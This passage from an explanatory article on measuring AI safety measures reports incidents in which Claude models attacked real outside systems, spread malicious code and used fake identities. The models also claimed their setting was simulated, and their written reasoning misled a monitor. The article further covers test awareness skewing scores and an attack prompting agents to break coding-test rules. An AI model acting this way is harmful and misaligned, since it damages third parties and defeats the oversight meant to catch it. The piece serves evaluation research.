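Comparing the ceiling with the original 13% also assumes that recognising a test never makes a model behave worse. Events in 2026 gave reason to doubt this.

### When the model says that nothing is real

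Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained access to real computer systems during exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

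Anthropic first said, in July, that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have inferred so much about what Claude believed from what Claude said. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the output from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs at about 1% of its steps.

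The researchers also reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload, and added evidence that the systems were real. In 88% of runs, up from about 11%, the model said that its target might be real, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, with or without the added evidence. It abandoned the original route only when the researchers inserted a plain statement that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet.

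If changing what the model says about whether the setting is real leaves its actions much the same, its plan may be producing those claims. The records alone would suggest the reverse, that it acted harmfully because it thought the setting was simulated. The timing fits the first explanation. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on the plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers, but fewer than 200 steps later the figure was about 15%. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

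The model's answers also depended on the apparent reader. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note, and 13% otherwise. An evaluator who measures awareness by asking about it may therefore change the answer.

Anthropic compared models in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

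The newer models' rates in real use could be much lower than this, or about the same. Suppose the claim that the setting is simulated appears in 60% of a model's test runs, and the model acts harmfully in half of those, for a rate of 30%. If the claim appears in only 2% of comparable real situations, the rate there is 1%. But if an impossible task leads the model to reason its way to the claim just as often when the setting is real, the rate is still 30%. The Mythos 5 incident makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

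Using Mythos 5 as the baseline also makes its successors look better. Four older Claude models had rates of 21% to 39% on the same test, so the newer models' rates of 31% and 33% are not clearly an improvement on them. The newer models did better than all four on a second test, which measured attempts to break out of a restricted environment. Opus 5 tried this in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, compared with 35% to 70% for the older four and 59% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions against reading much into the exact figures, partly because the AI system that ran the simulations was trying to draw out misconduct.

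### Training the same model twice

Anthropic has some evidence that training a model on impossible tasks can reduce biased reasoning. It built tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and one without them, then released the version without them, which staff had found much more usable. Its alignment tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

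Researchers later took a copy of the model saved midway through one stage of its training and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. They compared the result with the finished Mythos 5, which came from the same copy, on 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. A grading model scored each run from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 for the saved copy, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks.

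Comparing the two later versions is about as close as an evaluator can get to observing both potential outcomes, because they share so much of their history. The score fell by 2.4 points, from 5.2 to 2.8, with the extra tasks and by 1.1 points without them, so 1.3 points of the fall can be attributed to the tasks. A before-and-after comparison would have overstated this effect as the full 2.4 points.

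Even the gap of 1.3 may not be due entirely to the tasks. The finished Mythos 5 had also been trained with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which could explain part of the gap if the other version had not. The scores also come from simulations, so the extra training may have lowered them partly by making the model better at recognising what the simulations were for.

### The UK institute's incident

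The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026 during a cybersecurity exercise. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs overall. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

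In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated this case in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and harmful. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

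They then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they cannot confidently attribute the newer models' better behaviour to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) overstates the institute's position when it describes Anthropic and the institute as disagreeing over whether training or awareness explains the improvement.

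Test awareness alone could explain the whole fall from Mythos 5's 60% to Opus 5's 1% only if Opus 5 recognised at least 59% of the tests. This assumes that the 60% is accurate, that Opus 5 is no better than Mythos 5 in real situations, and that it never attacks when it recognises a test. The minimum of 59% applies if Opus 5 would otherwise have attacked in every test it recognises. If it recognises tests at random, it must recognise about 98% of them, because 60% of the remaining 2% is about 1%.

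Counting remarks in the chain of thought may not show whether a model recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified one in 45%. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the rate of unprompted recognition was presumably between 2% and 45%. A gap of that size would make the 4.9% ceiling for o3 meaningless.

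A model can also score low for reasons unrelated to its alignment or its awareness of being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning for stopping short mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. It might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that bias a test in opposite directions. A model that thinks someone is judging its alignment may behave better than it would in real use, so the test understates its misconduct. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so the test overstates its misconduct.

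A model's suspicion that it is being judged and its belief that its surroundings are fake can both affect the same before-and-after comparison. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the test runs it believes are real, in none of those where it suspects it is being judged, and in half of those where it thinks its surroundings are fake. If these make up 40%, 40% and 20% of runs, it misbehaves in 14% of runs overall. If retraining changes the shares to 35%, 60% and 5%, the overall rate falls to 6%. The rate in real use stays at 10%, so the test overstates misconduct before retraining and understates it afterwards.

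The test may overstate misconduct by GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. The model tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it said that its tool results were fabricated. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, think this awareness may have driven some of the misconduct, though they still find the behaviour concerning.

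They also tried a simple safety measure, a line in the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct in early testing, unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The line may have cleared up an ambiguity, but it may also have hinted at what the test was about.

### Making tests harder to recognise

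If recognizing a test distorts a model's score, evaluators can try to make tests look more like ordinary work. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulation of a coding assistant inside an AI company. The simulation builds on Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the user and the computer system for the model under test. In the new simulation, models were much less likely than in Petri to raise the possibility that they were being tested.

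The institute also tried to find out how the models recognized the tests. It took real tasks from its staff's use of a coding assistant and ran them through the simulation. The models couldn't reliably tell these runs from records of the original work, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. But when asked, they could still reliably tell the institute's alignment tests from ordinary use, so the remaining clues seem to be in the tasks.

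UK AISI used this simulation to look for sabotage of safety research by three Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5) and found none. This is better evidence than finding no sabotage in a cruder simulation would be. Also, a model that can pick out a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. But the institute points out that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it was confident of succeeding, which these tests might not catch. UK AISI has since added a test that starts a model partway through an act of sabotage, to see whether it continues.

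Keeping tests realistic gets harder as models improve. To test GPT-6 Astra, Souly and colleagues gave the AI system running the simulation extra tools for details it tended to get wrong, and let it go back and fix mistakes Astra had noticed. Astra's reasoning still contained frequent doubts about whether its environment was real. Testing on real systems would be more convincing, but it could also cause real harm, as the institute's July incident showed.

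Evaluators could instead discard every run in which the model mentions a test. This would still leave in runs where the model recognizes the test without saying so, and it can distort the comparison between the old and new models. If retraining makes a model recognize the scenarios with the most blatant temptations as tests and say so, discarding those runs removes the hardest cases from the new model's results but leaves them in the old model's.

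Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Models sometimes say this when it isn't true. OpenAI has reported such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the models were doing real work. Misconduct in an imperfect simulation is therefore more informative than good conduct by a model that may have recognised the test.

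### Counting misconduct outside tests

Developers can also count incidents in real use, but the models' written reasoning can distort that count too. Anthropic tried one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews records for dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written claims that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. If a company left the reasoning in when counting incidents before and after retraining, a model that had become better at explaining away its conduct would look safer.

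Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. In another of the four incidents, a research model stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. The monitor flagged that incident, but probably only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning.

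## What happens when developers and deployers respond?

Companies rarely change one thing at a time. Suppose the developer of chatbot A installs a filter and, in the same week, retrains the model and starts sending risky conversations to a more cautious model. The consistency assumption fails because there is no single version of the measure, and anyone comparing outcomes before and after would credit the filter with the effects of everything that changed that week.

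The company may also publish harm counts only when they look good, or train the model on the questions evaluators ask. Either choice breaks the assumption that measurement stays consistent over time. The company need not be acting in bad faith in any of these cases. Making three improvements at once is good for anyone who wants a safer chatbot, even though it makes each one harder to judge.

### ChatGPT for Teens

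On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a bundle of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for families, tested it through its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 4,000 prompts. Testers ran about half of them in the five weeks before the launch and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

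ChatGPT refused romantic and sexual role play both before and after the launch, and it generally gave no instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. Other protections made little difference. OpenAI had said the chatbot should not imply that it has feelings, but ChatGPT still told testers its favourite colour. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, as it had before the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me." With Study mode off, it usually suggested turning the mode on but still completed all 80 homework assignments, compared with about 80% of assignments before the launch.

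ChatGPT's help in a crisis mostly got worse. Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201 prompts.

| Share of replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave a hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
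| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, as the assessment's summary says, but it had missed 23% before. The difference is about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. The ten-point fall in hotlines is harder to attribute to chance.

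The cause of the fall is also unclear. The timing of the teen features was not random, although the testers call the launch a natural experiment. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the teen settings from those of any change to the underlying model between July and late September. Replies became about half as long, and the share containing a question fell from nearly all to 13%. A new model that OpenAI gave to everyone could have caused both changes.

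Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped. The model would be the more likely cause if adults had also seen ten points fewer hotlines, and the teen settings if adults had seen no change. The testers did open accounts registered to 19-year-olds, but they used them to check whether ChatGPT would detect that the user was really a child. After about 1,000 prompts over seven days, some of which said outright that the user was 13, ChatGPT had not moved any of the accounts to the teen version.

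Even the teen version changed during the second round of testing. OpenAI announced alerts to parents about eating disorders on 18 August but did not switch them on until 10 September, more than two weeks after that round began.

### What the same prompts can and cannot show

Repeating a fixed set of prompts is a good way to detect a change in a product's answers. The testers used the same prompts both times, so changes in who uses ChatGPT or what they ask can't explain the results.

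But the test doesn't measure harm to teenagers, because no teenagers took part. A hotline number might help a teenager in crisis more than encouragement to turn to a parent, which became more common, or it might help less. The prompts also don't reflect how often real teenagers raise each subject. This could matter a great deal, because the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts.

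Suppose teenagers start 100 conversations about depression and 100 about substance use. At those rates, 67 would have produced a hotline before the launch and 61 after it. If they instead start 100 about depression and 300 about substance use, the number rises from 75 before the launch to 177 after it. The same change in the product could therefore lower the number of hotlines teenagers see or more than double it, depending on what they ask about.

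This may be partly why OpenAI's account differs. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's reply that its own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. Both claims could be true. If OpenAI counted displays rather than the share of crisis conversations that led to one, the number might also have risen just because more teenagers used ChatGPT once school started.

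The other dispute is about alerts to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Accounts that had been used to discuss such subjects for weeks did trigger a few alerts, so the testers inferred that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

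ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls became active. OpenAI told the testers that linking accounts takes about three hours to take effect. This delay would explain the same pattern, because the accounts with a long history had also been linked for longer. The article also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI.

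Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, replied in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several of the new accounts had been linked for longer than the delay and still produced no alerts. That counts against OpenAI's explanation, but how strongly depends on how many accounts "several" refers to. If there were five, a system that catches 45% of these conversations would miss all five about one time in 20.

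### OpenAI's own estimates

OpenAI had published much more encouraging numbers a year earlier. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that undesired replies were 65% to 80% less common in the 3 October 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model than in the 15 August version. A reply is undesired if it doesn't fully comply with the company's written guides to good and bad answers, which it calls taxonomies.

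OpenAI measured the change by estimating the rate of undesired replies in real traffic, running automated tests on difficult conversations, and asking clinicians to rate replies. The automated-test figures below are derived from the scores it reports.

| Fall in undesired replies | Real traffic | Automated tests | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
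| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians' column isn't comparable with the others, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older one.

The two largest automated figures come from new tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. This is a sensible way to find things to fix, but it biases the comparison in favor of the next model. Suppose the old and new models each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, and only 10 of those failures overlap. On a test of the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, though their overall failure rates are the same. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

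The traffic estimates are closer to what we want to know, but they depend on the definition of an undesired reply, the method of finding sensitive conversations, and the mix of users all staying the same.

OpenAI probably used the same definition for both versions, since it describes their replies in terms of its current taxonomies. But it doesn't explain how it sampled or graded the August traffic.

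Detection is a bigger worry, because a change in the detector can lower the measured rate of undesired replies even if the model stays the same. OpenAI estimates that only 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it accepts some false alarms to find them. Suppose that in August its detector flags 1,000 conversations, 200 of which contain an undesired reply, and that by October a looser detector flags the same 1,000 and another 1,000 harmless ones. The measured rate drops from 20% to 10%. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same detector throughout, but it says that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the figures for such rare events.

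The mix of users may have changed too. Many students went back to school between the two dates, and OpenAI says its estimates of how common these conversations are could shift as users' behaviour changes. A rate measured on real traffic, unlike one measured on a fixed set of prompts, depends on which conversations users start, so a drop could mean that the model handled hard conversations better or that there were fewer of them.

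OpenAI was also changing the rest of the product. On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised parental controls within a month and said it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By the end of September it had begun testing a system that could switch models for a single message, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT that Willison (2025) reproduced.

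OpenAI credits the 65% fall for psychosis and mania to the new model. It credits the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to both the model and "additional safeguards", so another company can't tell from that figure whether to copy the model training or the routing.

Outside testers saw some of the same improvement. That November, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT and three rivals had got better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still failed to recognise other conditions that affect young people. Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe* quotes the report's finding that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, whereas OpenAI had claimed over 95% reliability in long ones. However, OpenAI's test used conversations in which someone asks for instructions for suicide or self-harm, while the outside testers tried many more conditions.

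### New York's missing audits

In both cases, the company disclosed some unflattering information or someone else found it. New York City's law on hiring software shows what can happen when companies have more control over what the public sees.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to post a summary online. The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and 50 men and 40 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law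 144 sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about the tool. Employers decide for themselves whether their software is influential enough to count, so an employer without a posted audit could be ignoring the law, have no such tool, or have lawyers who think its tool is exempt. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

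The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below that line. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer might well prefer not to post a bad audit, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could cost much more. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

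Selective publication can greatly distort a trend. Suppose 100 employers use hiring tools, 60 with an impact ratio of 0.9 and 40 with a ratio of 0.7. In the first year all of them publish their audits, so the average is 0.82 and 40% of audits fall below 0.8. In the second year nobody changes their tool, but 30 of the employers with low ratios stop publishing. The average of the 70 remaining audits is 0.87, and only 14% fall below 0.8. A newspaper could report that bias had dropped by almost two-thirds. The published figures would be the same even if the tools at those 30 employers had become much worse.

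Someone who knew there were 100 employers could at least see that 30 audits were missing, but in New York nobody outside the companies knows how many audits there should be.

A longer search didn't solve the problem. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers and auditors had posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, so nobody could compare the two unless somebody had saved a copy of the earlier one.

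Audits can also leave out applicants. In the example where 50 men and 40 women advanced, suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often put a tool below the 0.8 threshold.

The auditor may also be able to choose what to measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process around it. If the tool passes 50 men and 45 women, its ratio is 0.9. If recruiters then hire 20 of the men and 12 of the women, the ratio for the whole process is 0.6.

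Official inspections also appear to have missed problems. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency.

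The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect tougher enforcement by the agency in general. If recorded violations of the hiring law now rise from one to 17, the increase may only reflect more thorough inspections. A study of how these tools affect workers would be more informative than either count, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires one.

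### Tuning to the test

A company that knows how evaluators will score it can raise its score without reducing harm, as Goodhart's law predicts. For example, the Youth AI Safety Institute wants ChatGPT to offer help in at least 95% of the cases that warrant it. OpenAI could reach 100% by adding a hotline number to every reply. ChatGPT already gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the experts judged that none of them needed one. The testers worry that teenagers who constantly see such referrals will stop reading them.

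OpenAI's own figures have a milder form of the same problem, because OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach the model and to measure the result. A better score shows that the model has learned the taxonomies, but whether users are better off depends on how good the taxonomies are, which isn't always clear. Clinicians who rated the same replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

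But some tuning is legitimate. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. If a good reply shouldn't confirm the delusion, and OpenAI trains the model not to confirm it, then the training is the safety measure and the higher score is a sign that it worked. Training a model to pass a test does no harm if the only practical way to pass is to do what we wanted. The hotline count fails this condition because a model can easily pass without helping anyone.

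Held-out tests, which evaluators keep secret from the company, can help to show whether a model has improved generally or only on the published test. Suppose evaluators write 400 prompts, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. At first the model answers 60% of each half acceptably. A year later it scores 95% on the published half. If it scores 90% on the secret half, then 30 of the 35 points carry over to prompts that the company has never seen. If it scores 62%, the company has mostly taught the model the published answers. Without a random split, a lower score on the secret half might just mean that those prompts are harder.

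OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept its new test conversations out of training. The improvement in real traffic is some evidence that the model learned more than the test answers, though there are doubts about how OpenAI measured that improvement.

When a company runs the product being tested, a prompt is only reliably secret the first time someone uses it. Testers have to type their prompts into ChatGPT, and OpenAI trains on teenagers' conversations by default, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. The July prompts had therefore reached OpenAI's servers before the testers reused them in September. There is no sign that OpenAI trained on them, and the fall in hotline referrals suggests that it didn't tune the model to that part of the test.

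Held-out prompts also miss whatever their writers failed to consider. If a test counts hotlines, a chatbot that adds one to every reply would pass on both the held-out prompts and those developers have seen. A model that recognises tests could also behave well on both sets. Detecting the needless hotlines requires a different measure, such as one that also penalises unnecessary referrals, or a second test designed by people who had no part in writing the first.

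## Does randomisation solve the problem?

Randomisation solves part of the problem. If a coin flip decides which accounts get a filter, harm can't influence who gets it, and outside events affect both groups alike.

Randomly assigning a filter to accounts doesn't stop people from responding in ways that distort the comparison. Someone with a filtered account can ask a friend with an unfiltered one to send the request, so the filter in one group affects the other group's results. The filter may also drive away the heaviest abusers, so that the accounts still active in the two groups are no longer alike. And a trial on a few accounts can't reveal responses that appear only when everyone has the filter, such as a website of jailbreaks, which few people would build for a filter that affects one user in a hundred.

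### Flipping a coin inside an agent's run

The model can respond to a safety measure too, and randomisation can capture some of its responses. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps. They randomised an intervention at every decision point in a run, instead of once per run.

In one of their experiments, an agent handles customers' orders by calling tools, which are functions that look up or change a shop's records. Each time the agent proposes a call, the software freezes the proposal and chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to let it go ahead or send it to a second AI model for review. The reviewer can approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The agent then carries on until the task ends, and the software randomises each later call in the same way.

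Let Aₜ be 1 if the coin assigns an intervention at decision point t and 0 if it doesn't. Let Hₜ be the history up to that flip, which includes the task, the earlier flips and the call the agent has just proposed. Y is the outcome at the end of the run, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The number of decision points can vary, because a review may change how many calls the agent later makes. The method uses only these records, so the researchers don't need access to the model's internals.

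The effect of one review depends on what happens later in the run. Sawarni and colleagues therefore define it relative to a policy π, a rule for when to intervene after the current decision:

b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h].

Here Yₜ(1; π) is the outcome if the agent's call at point t is reviewed and π governs everything afterwards, and Yₜ(0; π) is the outcome if that call goes ahead without review. Statisticians call the difference between the two a blip.

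The blip with randomised continuation is the effect of one review when coin flips still decide the later ones, and the blip with no-treatment continuation is the effect when no more reviews follow. Sawarni and colleagues average each blip over similar decision points that agents reached during the randomised runs, such as all proposed order cancellations. Their third quantity is the policy gain, V(π) − V(π₀), where V(π) is the average outcome when rule π applies throughout the run and π₀ is the rule of never intervening. For example, it could measure the benefit of reviewing every proposed cancellation.

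Suppose a run has two calls that can be reviewed, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time if neither is reviewed and 80% of the time if either or both are. Reviewing the first call adds 20 percentage points if the second is not reviewed. If a coin flip decides the second review, reviewing the first call adds only 10 points, because the agent would succeed 70% of the time without it. Reviewing both calls adds 20 points compared with reviewing neither. Adding up the no-treatment blips (the average effect of each review when no later review follows) would give 30 instead. The first blip is 20 points. If a coin flip also decides the first review, the second blip averages 10, because the second review adds 20 points in the half of runs without a first review and nothing in the rest.

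### From coin flips to estimates

Sawarni and colleagues need four assumptions to identify these quantities: consistency, no interference between runs, sequential exchangeability and positivity. Sequential exchangeability means that, given the history, each assignment is unrelated to how the run would turn out with or without the intervention. Randomisation guarantees this. Positivity means that every assignment a policy calls for had some chance of happening in the experiment.

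Under these assumptions, the blip with randomised continuation is a difference between two observable averages:

b(h; g) = E[Y | Hₜ = h, Aₜ = 1] − E[Y | Hₜ = h, Aₜ = 0],

where g is the coin-flipping policy. Few runs share exactly the same history, so the researchers train a model to predict the outcome with the intervention (m₁) and without it (m₀). They then correct the predictions using what happened. If e is the probability of intervention, each decision point gets the score

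m₁ − m₀ + (A/e)(Y − m₁) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − m₀),

and the estimate for a group is its average score. This method is called augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW). Suppose the model predicts success 70% of the time with a review and 60% without. If the agent's call gets a review and the task succeeds, the score is 0.1 + 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.7. If the task fails, it is 0.1 + 2 × (0 − 0.7) = −1.3. Because the researchers know e, the scores average out to the true effect even when the predictions are wrong. The predictions for each run come from a model trained on other runs, so that no run helps to predict its own outcome.

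The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few runs happen to follow the policy of interest. With ten decision points, only one run in 1,024 would have no reviews at all. Sawarni and colleagues therefore assume that a blip is a weighted sum of recorded features, such as which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call failed. This is a structural nested mean model. For the no-treatment blip, they subtract the estimated effects of later reviews from each run's outcome. They then choose the weights so that, after they also remove the effect of the current review, what is left is unrelated to the current coin flip. Choosing weights this way is called g-estimation. The value of a policy is then

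V(π) = E[Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) · b(Hₜ; π)].

The sum adds a blip wherever the policy would have intervened but the coin flip ruled it out, and subtracts one wherever the coin flip triggered an intervention the policy would not have made. Unlike AIPW, this method can give the wrong answer if the blip isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features.

### What the agent experiments found

The shop experiment used the τ-bench Retail benchmark, with 2,280 runs for each of two small agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. Reviews helped GPT-5 nano read and change records. For individual tools, the benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but the interval for changing payments included zero. Reviews had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 when averaged over all calls that read records, but they helped when the agent looked up account details.

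For GPT-5 nano, Sawarni and colleagues also checked their policy gains directly by running nine review policies 456 times each. Both these runs and the estimates from the randomised runs showed a gain for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell within the model-based interval for eight. That is encouraging, though wide intervals make this check easier to pass.

In ToolSandbox, agents operate a simulated phone and get a score for how well they complete each task. In ImpossibleBench, an agent solves coding problems, some with tests that contradict each other, and must not edit the tests. The randomised intervention in ImpossibleBench was an attack rather than a safety measure. After a failed attempt, the agent received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules. The table gives AIPW estimates for GPT-5 nano in ToolSandbox and Qwen3.5 Flash in ImpossibleBench.

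| Intervention and decision points | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Review of any time or calculation tool | +1.8 score points | −0.2 to 3.8 |
| Review of the tool that builds a timestamp | +6.9 score points | 1.2 to 12.6 |
| Attack after the first failed attempt | +3.3 points in rule-breaking | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| Attack after the fifth failed attempt | +9.4 points in rule-breaking | 2.9 to 15.9 |
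| Attack with under 50% of tests passing | +0.3 points in rule-breaking | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| Attack with at least 80% of tests passing | +5.7 points in rule-breaking | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The timestamp result may be partly luck. ToolSandbox had 49 groups of decision points, so if reviews did nothing, we would still expect two or three of the intervals to exclude zero. Sawarni and colleagues recommend testing such findings in a separate trial planned in advance.

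The agent seems most vulnerable to the attack when it is close to finishing. The intervals for the last two rows don't overlap, which is fairly good evidence of a difference, but the intervals for the first and fifth attempts overlap. The coin flip also didn't determine which runs reached a fifth failure. Each figure is a causal effect for the runs that got that far, so the gap between 3.3 and 9.4 may partly reflect which problems took the agent so long.

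These experiments capture an agent's responses within a run. If a review makes the agent more careful, or makes it careless because it expects the reviewer to catch its mistakes, the estimate includes the effect on the final outcome. But the assumption of no interference between runs excludes anything that carries over from one run to the next. An agent with a long-term memory might learn that reviewers never question refunds, a developer might retrain the agent on reviewed runs, or customers might discover which requests get through. In the shop experiment, an AI model played the customers, so they could not learn from earlier conversations. A company that reviewed only cancellations because of these results, and then retrained its agent under that policy, would need to run the experiment again.

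### When people refuse the coin flip

People can decline to take part in a trial, or take part selectively. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, reported in February that this had made one of its trials unreliable. The trial studied whether AI tools made software developers faster, so it is not direct evidence about safety measures, but the same thing could happen in a trial of a filter.

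In METR's first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish a task when they could use AI (interval 2% to 39% longer). In August METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for it. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI (interval 38% faster to 9% slower) and the new ones were 4% faster (interval 15% faster to 9% slower), but both intervals include zero effect.

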